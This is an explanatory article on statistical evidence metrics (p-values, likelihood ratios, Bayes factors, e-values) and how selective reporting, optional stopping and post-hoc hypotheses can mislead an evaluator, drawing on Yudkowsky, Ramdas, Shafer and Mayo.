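# Selective Reporting and the Manipulation of Evidence Metrics

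## Evidence metrics and the ways to manipulate them

An evidence metric is a number that measures how strongly data support one claim over another. The best known is the p-value, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900 and Ronald Fisher popularized. The main alternatives are the likelihood ratio, the Bayes factor and the e-value.

One party usually reports such a number to another. The reporter (a person, a company or an AI system) holds the evidence and decides what to show. The evaluator reads the report and uses it to form a belief or make a decision, as a regulator does with a drug company's trials. The evaluator often cannot check the underlying evidence, and the reporter often has a stake in what the evaluator concludes. Selective reporting means showing some true results and leaving out others because of what they would suggest. The reporting rule is the rule the reporter uses to decide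 which results to show, and the evaluator may or may not know it.

P-hacking is the practice of getting a small p-value from unremarkable data, and researchers have found many ways to do it. Advocates of likelihood ratios and e-values cite proofs that nobody can exploit those metrics in the same way. The proofs are sound, but they assume the evaluator sees all the data.

### One sequence of flips, several numbers

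Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, wrote a dialogue about whether a coin that lands heads five times and then tails (HHHHHT) favours heads. In it, a Scientist defends p-values, and a Bayesian wants journals to print likelihoods instead.

The Scientist starts from a null hypothesis, the default claim being tested, which here is that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It depends on what other results were possible, and therefore on when the reporter planned to stop flipping. If the reporter planned six flips, there were 64 equally likely sequences. Two show the same face six times and twelve show one face five times, so 14 are at least as lopsided as HHHHHT, and p = 14/64 = 0.22. If the reporter planned to flip until the first tail, a result is at least as extreme when the first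 tail comes on the sixth flip or later. This requires the first five flips to be heads, so p = 1/32 = 0.03.

At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the same flips are "statistically significant" under one plan but not under the other. (Counting only sequences that lean towards heads would reduce 0.22 to 7/64 = 0.11, still well above the cut-off.) The difference can also go in the other direction. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the sequence HHTHHHHH, for which p is 0.035 if the plan was to flip eight times and 0.078 if the plan was to stop at five heads in a row.

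A plan to extend a trial can invalidate its p-value even if nobody carries the plan out. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a trial on 50 patients that ends with p = 0.1. The manager had been ready to pay for 30 more patients, but he is disappointed by the result and cancels the extension. The reported p-value is still invalid, because the trial would have continued to 80 patients if the first result had been better.

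Yudkowsky's Bayesian thinks it absurd that evidence about a coin should depend on the experimenter's private intentions. The Scientist reasonably replies that a p-value is meant to guarantee that a whole procedure will rarely raise a false alarm, and that this guarantee requires fixing the procedure in advance. He concedes that the stated plan is "an honor system". Whichever of them is right, the evaluator cannot see the experimenter's plan, so every p-value depends on a claim that the evaluator has to take on trust.

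A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis. If a coin is fair, the sequence HHHHHT has a probability of 1/64, about 1.6%. If the coin has a 5/6 chance of landing heads, the probability is (5/6)⁵ × 1/6, about 6.7%. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under another, here 4.3 in favour of the biased coin. The ratio can be updated after each flip, since a head multiplies it by 5/3 (5/6 divided by 1/2) and a tail multiplies it by 1/3.

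The plan does not affect this calculation. Both plans give the exact sequence HHHHHT the same probability, so the ratio is 4.3 under both. The ratio is still 4.3 if the reporter gives only the count, "five heads in six flips". Six sequences fit that count, so both likelihoods are multiplied by six, which cancels. Alexander Etz explains in a blog tutorial on likelihood that, in general, the sampling plan contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator of the ratio.

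A likelihood means little on its own. The same flips that favour the coin with a 5/6 chance of heads over the fair coin also favour the fair coin over one with a 1/6 chance of heads, by 146 to 1.

What an evaluator finally wants is usually the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule links it to the likelihood ratio, most simply in terms of odds:

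posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An evaluator who starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the coin is the 5/6 kind rather than fair ends with odds of 4.3 to 10, a probability of 30%. One who starts at even odds ends at 81%. Because the posterior depends so much on the starting odds, Yudkowsky's Bayesian wants papers to report likelihoods and leave posteriors to the reader. Readers can then multiply the likelihood ratios from independent experiments, so a ratio of 4 from one and 9 from another give a combined ratio of 36.

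So far we have compared the fair coin with one particular biased coin. The hypothesis that the coin is biased by some unknown amount has no single likelihood. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that handles unknown parameters by averaging the likelihood over a prior, which is a set of weights on the parameters' possible values, chosen before seeing the data. With equal weight on every possible rate of heads, the average probability of HHHHHT is 1/42. The fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/64, so the Bayes factor against the fair coin is 64/42, or about 1.5. This is much weaker evidence than the earlier ratio of 4.3, because the average includes many rates that make these flips improbable.

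The e-value, which comes from a different tradition, is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. *Safe Testing* (2019) interprets it as a bet in which a gambler pays one dollar for a ticket that returns as many dollars as the e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler expects no profit, so a large payout casts doubt on the null. Suppose the gambler's money is multiplied by 5/3 on each head and by 1/3 on each tail. After HHHHHT, one dollar has become $4.29, which is also the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is an e-value here because the two factors average exactly 1 for a fair coin. Its reciprocal, 0.23, serves as a cautious p-value.

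E-values and Bayes factors differ when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. An e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under each of them, whereas most Bayes factors meet this bound only on average over the prior. A small e-value also does not generally support the null. For example, a gambler who never bets keeps an e-value of 1 however the coin lands, a case Chugg and colleagues present in symbols. When data arrive one at a time, statisticians use an e-process, a running e-value whose guarantee holds under any stopping rule that uses only the data collected so far.

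### What a reporter can do to the number

A reporter who wants a particular verdict can stop collecting data when the results look good, choose the experiment, choose the hypothesis after seeing the data, leave results out, or falsify data. Only falsification always requires a false statement about the data. The other tactics can work with true statements alone, though reporting a p-value sometimes involves a false statement about the study plan.

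Optional stopping means deciding when to stop an experiment based on the results so far. Suppose a reporter flips a fair coin six times and tests it, then flips three more times and tests again if the first result is not significant. Six flips are significant only if all show the same face, which happens 3.1% of the time, and nine flips are significant if eight or more show the same face, which happens 3.9% of the time. Each test alone has a false positive rate below 5%, but the chance that at least one is significant is 28/512, or 5.5%, and it rises with every further test. A reporter who then quotes the p-value for a fixed number of flips has misdescribed the experiment, even if only by leaving out the stopping plan. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on that plan, so leaving it out doesn't make the ratio wrong. If we had stopped flipping our coin one flip earlier, we would have seen HHHHH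 and a ratio of 12.9, which is the correct figure for an experiment that really ended there.

An experimenter chooses the experiment before there are any data. Someone who wants the evaluator to keep believing that the coin is fair can flip it just once, which can raise the odds of the 5/6 coin by a factor of at most 5/3, if it lands heads. This is honest as long as the report describes the experiment that took place, and an evaluator can see that one flip is a weak test. Running five experiments and presenting only one is different because it leaves out results.

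The third tactic, fitting the hypothesis to the data, is harder to judge. Of all possible rates of heads, 5/6 best fits five heads in six flips. If the reporter picked it in advance, 4.3 is a fair measure of the evidence. If the reporter picked the best-fitting rate after seeing the flips, the ratio could not have been below 1 for any sequence. With a fair coin, it would average 3.8 over the 64 possible sequences, so it is no longer an e-value. Chugg and colleagues warn that choosing the best-fitting alternative can exaggerate the evidence for it. The extreme case is the hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce only HHHHHT, which gives a ratio of 64 to 1 over the fair coin.

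Yet each of these ratios is correct for the two hypotheses it compares. Etz, replying to a critic under his tutorial, argues that a hypothesis's origin does not change its relative support. Yudkowsky accepts the ratio and makes the correction in the prior. Six flips allow 64 equally arbitrary "rigged" hypotheses, so each deserves at most 1/64 of the prior belief the evaluator gives to that kind of rigging. This cancels the 64 to 1 ratio, but only if the evaluator adjusts the prior accordingly.

 

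Whether the evidence appears to support a hypothesis can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Etz gives the example of 300 heads in 500 flips. The data favor a fair coin over one that lands heads 75% of the time by nearly 24 million to one, but they favor a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over a fair coin by nearly 24 thousand to one. A report that gives only the first comparison can make the fair coin look well supported without stating anything false.

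A report that leaves results out can also contain only true statements. Suppose the reporter makes all six flips but shows only the first five, HHHHH, with a likelihood ratio of 12.9. That ratio is correct for the five flips shown but three times the ratio for all six. An honest reporter who stopped after five flips would send the same report. The report would contain a false statement only if the reporter added that these were all the flips. A naive reader, meaning an evaluator who treats the results shown as all the results, would assume so anyway.

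Advocates of the newer metrics acknowledge that they depend on honest and complete reporting. Yudkowsky's Bayesian says that likelihood functions cannot deceive anyone "unless you are literally lying about the data or omitting data". Ramdas and Wang attach the same condition to e-values, which fail if someone removes the first few tails from a series of coin tosses or presents only the best of several batches. The American Statistical Association also asks for full reporting with p-values, in a list of principles reproduced in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

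A reporter can falsify the data by changing the final tail to a head, then claim HHHHHH and a ratio of 21.4. No formula applied to the reported flips will reveal the change.

### Two senses of "non-exploitable"

Calling a metric non-exploitable can mean that no strategy shifts the evaluator's belief on average. An evaluator who gives even odds to the fair coin and the 5/6 coin assigns a 2/3 chance to a head on the next flip. A head would raise the probability of the biased coin from 50% to 62.5%, and a tail would lower it to 25%. Weighted by their chances, those posteriors average exactly 50%. The average stays the same even if the reporter flips more often or stops at a convenient moment. Yudkowsky has this sense in mind when he denies that any procedure can push a Bayesian in a direction the Bayesian could predict.

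The other meaning is that no strategy passes a given threshold more often than a stated rate when the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, a likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses, or any e-process, has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k under the null, however long the reporter keeps collecting data.

Choosing when to stop does help a reporter in this second sense, up to that limit. Suppose the evaluator will act on a ratio of 4 or more, and the coin is fair. With six flips fixed in advance, the reporter needs at least five heads, which has a chance of 7/64, or 11%. A reporter who may stop at any point within the six flips also succeeds with every sequence that begins HHH, since three heads already give a ratio of 4.6. This raises the chance to 11/64, or 17%, and no stopping rule can raise it above 25%.

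The guarantees rest on different probabilities. The average-belief guarantee uses the evaluator's own prior, and it holds for a Bayes factor whose prior the evaluator shares. The threshold guarantee needs no prior and concerns only cases where the null hypothesis is true. Many Bayes factors lack this second guarantee when the null covers several possibilities. An e-value has it, but people should not necessarily multiply their odds by an e-value. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of bits is random by compressing it with zip. Strong compression yields a large e-value against randomness, though nobody believes that zip describes how the bits arose.

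Neither guarantee holds if the hypothesis was fitted afterwards or a result was left out. The "rigged to produce exactly this" hypothesis scores 64 on any six flips, and a reporter who may discard tails can reach any threshold by waiting for enough heads. An evaluator who has all the flips can ignore the reporter's favourite hypothesis and compute the likelihoods for better ones, but if flips are missing, the evaluator has to reason about the reporting rule as well as the coin.

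## Why likelihood ratios are said to be impossible to exploit

The guarantees about average belief and about thresholds both have short proofs that hold for every stopping rule. The Bayesian in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that violating them is as impossible as adding 3 to 5 and getting 7.

### The average posterior equals the prior

Suppose an evaluator gives a hypothesis H the probability P(H), and an experiment will end in exactly one of several results. Write P(e) for the probability that the evaluator gives to result e beforehand. After seeing e, the evaluator's posterior is P(H and e) divided by P(e). To average the posterior over all the results, we multiply each one by the chance of its result and add them up:

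Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The P(e) cancels, leaving the joint probability of H and each possible result. These probabilities add up to the prior. This theorem is called conservation of expected evidence.

The proof doesn't depend on how the experiment works. Adding a stopping rule only changes the list of possible results, which might now include "three heads, then stopped". So the evaluator would not expect any plan to raise their belief on average. A plan can make a small rise likely, but only if it also carries a small chance of a large fall. If it has a 90% chance of raising a belief from 50% to 55%, then the other 10% of the time it must lower the belief to 5%.

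### The chance that a false hypothesis ever reaches 20

The second proof takes the null hypothesis to be true. Suppose it gives the next observation x the probability p(x), while the alternative gives it q(x). Seeing x multiplies the likelihood ratio by q(x)/p(x). If the null allows every observation that the alternative allows, the average of this factor is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

The likelihood ratio's expected value after the next observation equals its current value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. This one starts at 1 because, before any data arrive, there is no evidence favoring either hypothesis.

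Now let the reporter decide when to stop. Suppose the reporter stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20, and gives up after N observations if it never does. Stopping freezes the ratio, and freezing it cannot change its average, since a running ratio also stays level on average. The expected ratio at the end is therefore still 1. Let s be the chance that the reporter has reached 20. The successful runs end at 20 or more and the others end at zero or more, so

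1 ≥ 20 × s, and therefore s ≤ 1/20

The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for a reporter who never gives up. For any other threshold k, the same steps give a bound of 1/k. This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Ville presented it as a theorem about gambling, in which someone who starts with one unit of money has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

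The bound is nearly exact when the ratio moves in small steps. Ramdas and colleagues attribute most of the slack to overshoot, because a ratio that moves in jumps usually lands above the threshold rather than on it. With the 5/6 coin from the previous section, each head multiplies the ratio by 5/3, so a ratio that passes 20 lands between 20 and 33.3. If the reporter flips a fair coin forever, the ratio shrinks towards zero in every run that fails, so the successful runs must account for the whole average of 1. The chance of success is therefore between 3% and 5%.

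The martingale also implies that a reporter who knows the null hypothesis is true should expect honest evidence to lower the evaluator's belief in the false claim. A posterior rises less and less steeply as the ratio grows, so ratios that average 1 produce posteriors that average no more than the prior. The evaluator from the previous section starts at even odds and moves to 62.5% after a head or 25% after a tail. If the coin is fair, each happens half the time, so the posterior averages about 44%, below the prior of 50%.

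P-values lack this protection. The psychologists Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce a table for a reporter who tests the data after every batch, using a 5% cut-off meant for a fixed sample, and stops at the first significant result. When the null hypothesis is true, this reporter gets a significant result 8% of the time with two tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty, and the chance approaches 100% as the tests continue. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reports in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) that the statistician I. J. Good used to say a follower of Fisher could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead, but a Bayesian could not.

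### Bets and second trials

Ville's proof used only two facts about the likelihood ratio, that it is never negative and that under the null its expected next value is no higher than its current one. A gambler's money has the same two properties if the gambler bets at fair odds and risks only what is already on the table. Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) builds an account of testing on this. A critic of a probability distribution P buys a non-negative payoff at a price equal to its expected value under P, as with the e-value's one-dollar ticket.

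Shafer shows that every such bet is a likelihood ratio, even if the critic has no alternative in mind. Let S(y) be the payoff when the outcome is y, scaled so that the bet's price is 1. Then the numbers S(y) × P(y) are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, Q. Dividing by P(y) gives S(y) = Q(y)/P(y), so the critic has in effect bet on Q against P.

The critic must declare the bet before the outcome is known. Anyone who knew the outcome in advance could have won as much as they liked, and Shafer writes that "pretending that I did would be cheating". In an earlier paper, *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010), he says people are less likely to overlook this requirement with bets than with significance tests, because nobody can carry out a betting strategy without first specifying it.

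Betting also handles the common case where one trial leads to another. Suppose a first trial yields an e-value of 18, which is promising but not conclusive, and a second research group runs its own trial only because of that result. *Safe Testing* proves that the group can multiply its e-value by the first one, even if it chose its sample size and its prior on the effect after studying the first trial's data. Given those data, the second e-value still has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, so the expected product is at most 18. Averaged over all possible first trials, the expected product is at most 1. *Safe Testing* calls combining trials this way optional continuation.

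Nobody needs to know the rule for continuing in order to interpret a likelihood ratio. If the first trial had p = 0.02, the group may not know whether it would also have continued at p = 0.04, but the likelihood ratio is the same either way. This avoids the problem in the previous section, where the disappointed manager's unused plan to extend a trial spoiled its p-value.

With e-values, continuing after a finished trial is easier than stopping in the middle of one. An e-value for a batch of 100 patients has its guarantee at patient 100. If a manager halts the trial at patient 60, it may not be clear how strong the evidence is. The trial needs an e-process to keep the guarantee when it stops early, and *Safe Testing* lists problems, such as comparing two proportions when neither is known, in which its e-values do not supply one.

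In exchange for this protection, e-values need more extreme data than p-values to reject the null, as Bon and Robert (2024) point out in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*. In one example in *Safe Testing*, a standard 5% test rejects when the sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, whereas a well-chosen e-value needs about 2.72. Bon and Robert also object that when someone tests e-values in sequence, only the first can be interpreted as a coherent Bayes factor. *Safe Testing* partly concedes this, noting that multiplying e-values can exactly match Bayesian updating when the null is a single distribution, but not always when it covers several.

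### Yudkowsky's claim and the simulation

The Bayesian in Yudkowsky's dialogue gives five reasons for publishing likelihoods, the last of which is that they resist manipulation. The Scientist finds this claim "very suspicious" and asks what happens if he keeps flipping a coin until he happens to have more heads than tails. The Bayesian answers, "You can't mislead me by telling me what a real coin actually did."

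The Scientist then proposes a program that flips a fair coin up to 300 times and checks the likelihood ratio after each flip, to see how often the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favour of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. The Bayesian replies that a friend has already written essentially the same program, and that this false evidence appeared at some point in 1.4% of runs.

That figure is well below Ville's limit of 5%, mainly because of the simulation's settings. Under a 55% hypothesis, each head multiplies the ratio by only 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. Reaching 20 from the start takes at least 32 heads in a row, and reaching it on the last flip takes 173 heads out of 300. Without the cap on flips, the chance would be between 4.5% and 5%, by the overshoot argument. If the Scientist had named a 60% coin in advance, he would have succeeded about 4% of the time within the same 300 flips. The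 simulation is correct, but it is a poor guide to how well a determined reporter could do.

The dialogue makes its general claim twice. The first version, quoted in the previous section, makes exceptions for lies and omitted data. Later, after invoking the theorem about average beliefs, the Bayesian says that nobody can p-hack likelihood functions "without you outright lying". This second version is false, because a researcher can leave out results without lying.

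This may just be loose wording, since the Bayesian discusses the problem of unpublished results elsewhere. He argues that reporting likelihoods would ease it because an experiment would no longer "fail". Ten flips with six heads, for example, would favour a fair coin over the coin that lands heads 5/6 of the time by 3.78 to 1. He adds that this would not solve the problem entirely, since journals would still find biased coins more exciting than fair ones.

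### Designing an experiment to pass a threshold

Even a reporter who discloses everything has some influence over an evaluator's decision. Evaluators often have to decide yes or no, such as whether to approve a drug, and the reporter can choose the experiment most likely to produce the answer they want.

Suppose an evaluator assigns probability p to a claim and will act if it rises to t. An experiment succeeds if it raises the probability to at least t, and s is the chance that this happens. The posterior, averaged over all possible results, must equal p. Successes alone contribute at least s × t to that average, so s can be at most p/t. The reporter reaches this limit only if every success raises the probability to exactly t and every failure lowers it to zero.

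The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor picks an investigation that always produces incriminating evidence against a guilty defendant and does so against an innocent one with probability 3/7. Incriminating evidence then appears with probability

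0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and when it does, the chance of guilt is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The judge convicts 60% of the time, although only 30% of defendants are guilty, and does so knowing exactly how the investigation worked.

The judge's beliefs are correct throughout, since half of the people convicted are guilty, just as the judge thinks. The investigation neither helps nor harms the judge's decisions, but it gains the prosecutor all the convictions. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be wrong about the guilty 30%. With it, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them wrongly, and is again wrong 30% of the time.

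With the same design, the probability of a false 20 to 1 reaches its maximum of 5%. Suppose a laboratory test is always positive if the alternative is true, and positive 5% of the time if the null is true. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20, and a negative result has a ratio of zero. A reporter with a false claim who runs this test once therefore has exactly a 5% chance of reaching 20. Shafer observes that an ordinary significance test at the 5% level is an all-or-nothing bet of this kind, which pays $20 for $1 if the result falls in the rejection region.

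The reporter takes a large risk in return. A negative result reduces the ratio to zero, which rules out the alternative, and no later evidence can raise it again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. It would be a poor gamble for a reporter who has a true claim and no such perfect test, but a reporter who knows the claim is false has less to lose.

### Choosing the alternative after seeing the data

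The room for manoeuvre grows if the reporter may also choose the hypothesis. Take n measurements that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and let the null hypothesis be that the mean is zero. Call the sample mean m, and let z = m√n be its distance from zero in standard errors. The likelihood ratio for a mean of μ over a mean of zero is

exp(nμm − nμ²/2)

The likelihood ratio is largest when μ equals m, the mean the reporter observed, where it equals exp(z²/2). A z of 3.29, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.001, gives exp(5.41), or about 224 to 1. A z of 1.96, the usual 5% cut-off, gives only 6.8 to 1.

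Fitting the hypothesis afterwards does little harm here if the sample size is fixed. To reach a likelihood ratio of 20, the reporter needs z to be at least 2.45 in either direction, which happens 1.4% of the time under the null. Fitting afterwards does far more harm when combined with optional stopping. Good's remark about the plane rests on a theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that z will eventually exceed any given value if sampling goes on long enough, even when the null is true. A reporter who waits for that moment and then names the best-fitting mean can obtain as large a likelihood ratio as they like.

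The largest values of z grow so slowly that a reporter who only kept taking measurements would typically need an astronomical number of them to reach 3.29. A reporter who can choose among many possible explanations, such as subgroups, outcomes or statistical models, can reach it much faster.

Averaging over a prior restores the bound. If each of several ratios has an expected value of 1 under the null, so does any weighted average of them, and Ville's inequality then applies to the average. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the statistician must choose the weights without looking at the data. In the simplest case, a reporter names 20 possible alternatives in advance and gives each a weight of 1/20. The average is then at least the best ratio divided by 20, so the reporter can use that figure and the bound still holds. If the best ratio is 224, the average is at least 11.

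For a mean that could take any value, *Safe Testing* uses a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its formula, rewritten in terms of z, gives a Bayes factor of

exp(½z² × n/(n + 1)) / √(n + 1)

With z = 3.29, this comes to 21 rather than 224 after 100 measurements, and only 2.2 after 10,000. The divisor √(n + 1) grows much faster than optional stopping can increase the numerator, so waiting no longer helps.

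The statistician can also update the alternative as data arrive, which Ramdas and colleagues call the plug-in method. For example, one can estimate the mean from the first ten measurements, use that estimate to bet on the eleventh, then update it before betting on the twelfth. The statistician still places each bet before seeing the observation that settles it, so the running product remains a martingale.

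### Does this count as hacking?

Readers of the dialogue have argued about whether its claim still holds. Both plans give the observed sequence the same probability. This answers the objection that reaching the sixth flip should itself be evidence, since a reporter who flips until the first tail will often stop earlier.

A critic can still object that the theorem about averages rules out hacking only in expectation. Suppose a regulator will approve a drug if its maker multiplies a stake by ten at a fair casino. No strategy makes money on average, but the choice of strategy still affects the chance of approval. The maker can succeed 10% of the time by risking the whole stake for a tenfold return, and can never succeed with a single double-or-nothing bet.

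The defence is that only the observed ratio counts, not the distribution it came from. An ambitious reporter will avoid experiments that could never produce strong evidence and pick one that could. If strong evidence then appears, the evaluator is right to be convinced, whatever the reporter hoped for.

The two sides also disagree about hypotheses chosen after seeing the data. Like Yudkowsky, the defender relies on the prior to correct for this. The critic objects that this changes the subject from the ratio to the posterior, and that an evaluator with good enough priors can read p-values correctly too. The critic adds that p-values become much harder to abuse if the reporter has to disclose all the data and name the alternative in advance. Someone who flips a fair coin for long enough will eventually find p < 0.05 against fairness, but by then the p-value against a 55% coin will probably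 be far smaller.

The defender also holds that anyone who publishes a scientific paper implicitly promises to disclose everything relevant, so leaving results out is a form of lying, and the dialogue's second wording is fine after all. The critic has a good answer: if every breach of that promise is a lie, then nobody can hack a p-value without lying either, and the supposed advantage of likelihood ratios over p-values disappears. A journal that rejects dull results also distorts the record, even if every author is honest.

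The disagreement is more about how the evaluator uses the likelihood ratio than about the mathematics. An evaluator who has all the data, uses their own prior and considers their own alternatives is unlikely to be misled by the reporter's choices. Replacing p-values with likelihood ratios does not give the same protection to a regulator who approves anything that shows a ratio of 20 for a hypothesis the applicant chose.

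### When optional stopping does trouble a Bayesian

Some statisticians think that ignoring the stopping rule is a mistake even with full data. At a meeting in 1959, Peter Armitage accepted that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but warned that if an investigator deliberately stopped on reaching a result far enough from the hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." Mayo agrees. She rejects the complaint that p-values depend on private intentions, because trying repeatedly until something turns up is a different and weaker test. She once asked Good whether the real lesson of his joke was that the Bayesian is allowed to cheat, and he replied that he had never thought of it that way.

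Mayo's best example uses a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over every possible mean. A Bayesian's 95% interval for the mean is then the same as the ordinary confidence interval. A reporter can therefore keep sampling until the interval excludes zero, which is certain to happen eventually even if the mean is zero. Mayo reports that James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defended the Bayesian position, conceded that an experimenter who gets such an interval this way "has done so honestly", but maintained that the result is misleading only from a frequentist viewpoint.

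The example does not contradict the proofs, because a flat prior over an infinite range is not a probability distribution, and it gives no weight to a mean of exactly zero. An evaluator who considers zero a serious possibility should give it some prior probability. The comparison then becomes a Bayes factor against a single null value, and the bound holds again if the prior on the other values is proper. The example still shows the risk of using convenient priors that do not express what anyone believes.

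Ramdas and colleagues make a similar distinction, citing a 2021 paper by Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald. Peeking at the data does not affect Bayesian inference if the prior represents the statistician's beliefs before seeing the data. Problems arise when people use default or pragmatic priors to test a null hypothesis that covers several possibilities, and these problems are especially severe when the prior depends on the sample size or other features of the data. If the prior changes as the sample grows, the ratio is no longer the running value of one bet, so the martingale argument does not apply.

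The bound can also fail when neither hypothesis is true. Sanborn and Hills simulated flips of a fair coin to compare the hypothesis that it lands heads 75% of the time with the hypothesis that it lands heads 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the ratio by 3 and each tail divides it by 3, so a lead of three heads or three tails is enough to pass 10 to 1 for the hypothesis it favours. Two experimenters with opposite preferences, each willing to flip up to 100,000 times, could both reach 10 to 1 for their preferred hypothesis almost every time. If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, which is closer to the first hypothesis, the experimenter who preferred the second still succeeded more than half the time.

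A reporter who wants to show no effect can also gain. Sanborn and Hills compared a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, spreading the prior evenly over all biases. False evidence of bias stayed within the bound when the coin was fair. But when the coin landed heads 55% of the time, an experimenter who stopped at a convenient moment could get 10 to 1 evidence for fairness more often than the bound suggests. With up to 200 flips, this experimenter did better than one looking for the truth. The bound only limits false evidence against a single null value, so a company that wants to report no side effect faces a weaker check. Sanborn and Hills nevertheless accept that the Bayesian reading of each Bayes factor remains correct.

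In *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, the statistician Andrew Gelman answers a reader's question about an early trial of the AIDS drug AZT, which ended ahead of schedule after 19 deaths among patients on placebo and one among those on the drug. Gelman is comfortable with collecting data until an effect appears, but he says the analysis can ignore the stopping rule only if the model allows for effects that change over time. If a drug's benefit fades, a trial that stops as soon as the results look good measures the benefit at its largest, and a model with a constant effect will project that benefit into the future.

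Gelman blames most of the remaining trouble on people who combine Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decisions, such as acting whenever a 95% interval excludes zero. One of his readers objected that a Bayesian can have a threshold too. If a useless treatment loses 95 units and a useful one gains 5, it is best to treat whenever the chance of benefit exceeds 95%. Gelman answered that such a sharp division makes no sense in dollars or lives. That may be right for many treatments, but approving a drug and convicting a defendant are yes-or-no decisions, and the judge in the prosecutor example made one while reasoning correctly as a Bayesian.

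The guarantees hold under the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sees all the results, and they are accurate | Both | The reported evidence can favour a false claim every time |
| The decision to stop uses only the data so far | Both | A reporter who has looked ahead can cut the data off at the best point |
| The hypotheses, or the weights on them, come before the data that test them | Threshold; also average belief, unless the evaluator corrects the prior | With optional stopping, a patient reporter can reach any ratio |
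| The evaluator's prior is a genuine probability distribution and expresses what the evaluator believes | Average belief | An interval can be certain to exclude the true value eventually |
| The null hypothesis is true, and the expected value is at most 1 under every distribution it covers | Threshold | Evidence for either side can pass the threshold more often than the bound allows |
| The model describes how the data arise, including changes over time | Both | Stopping at a good moment can exaggerate a passing effect |

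## How a true likelihood report misleads when results are left out

The assumption that the evaluator sees every result is the easiest of these to break without lying. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a salesman who must tell the truth but can leave some of it out. The salesman's plan for what to mention matters a great deal, whereas in Yudkowsky's view of optional stopping, an experimenter's plan for when to stop is irrelevant. These positions are consistent, though some readers found them hard to reconcile. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Deception by cherry picking* thought they contradicted each other, since a stopping rule is one way of controlling what the reader sees. The difference lies in how we calculate the likelihood of a report.

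### Three heads out of ten flips

The essay describes a coin that lands heads either 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, with both initially equally likely. A reporter flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

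Each head is twice as likely with the heads-biased coin, and each tail is twice as likely with the tails-biased one. A naive reader therefore multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 and gets a ratio of 8 to 1 in favor of the heads-biased coin, a probability of 89%. This is correct if the reporter would have reported those three flips however they landed.

Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, compares this with a reporter who reports every head and nothing else. The reader can then infer that the other seven flips were tails. Three heads and seven tails give odds of 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16, for a heads bias, which is a probability of about 6%.

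Now suppose the reporter picks three heads at random and reports which flips they were, but says nothing if there are fewer than three. Ten flips contain 120 possible sets of three, all equally likely to be reported, so the probability of this particular report is the probability of getting at least three heads divided by 120. The probability of at least three heads is 99.7% for the heads-biased coin and 70.1% for the tails-biased coin, so the likelihood ratio is 99.7/70.1, or about 1.4 to 1. The report is weak evidence because the tails-biased coin would usually produce at least three heads too.

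| Reporting rule | Ratio for a heads bias | Probability of a heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Name flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Name three heads at random, if there are three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Name the first three heads | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Name every head | 1 to 16 | 6% |

(If the reporter names the first three heads, the reader learns that six of the first nine flips were tails but learns nothing about the tenth.)

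Yudkowsky draws a parallel with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. The contestant's best choice depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room in each case. If the host always opens an unpicked door with an empty room behind it, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the door with the prize, the contestant should stay.

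With more flips to choose from, a reporter can mislead a naive reader much further. *Deception by cherry picking* gives an example where the coin really lands heads 1/3 of the time, but the reporter has 2,000 flips and selects 100 of them, 70 of which are heads. A reader who takes these for a random sample gets a ratio of 2⁷⁰/2³⁰, about a trillion to one in favour of the wrong coin.

### The likelihood of a report

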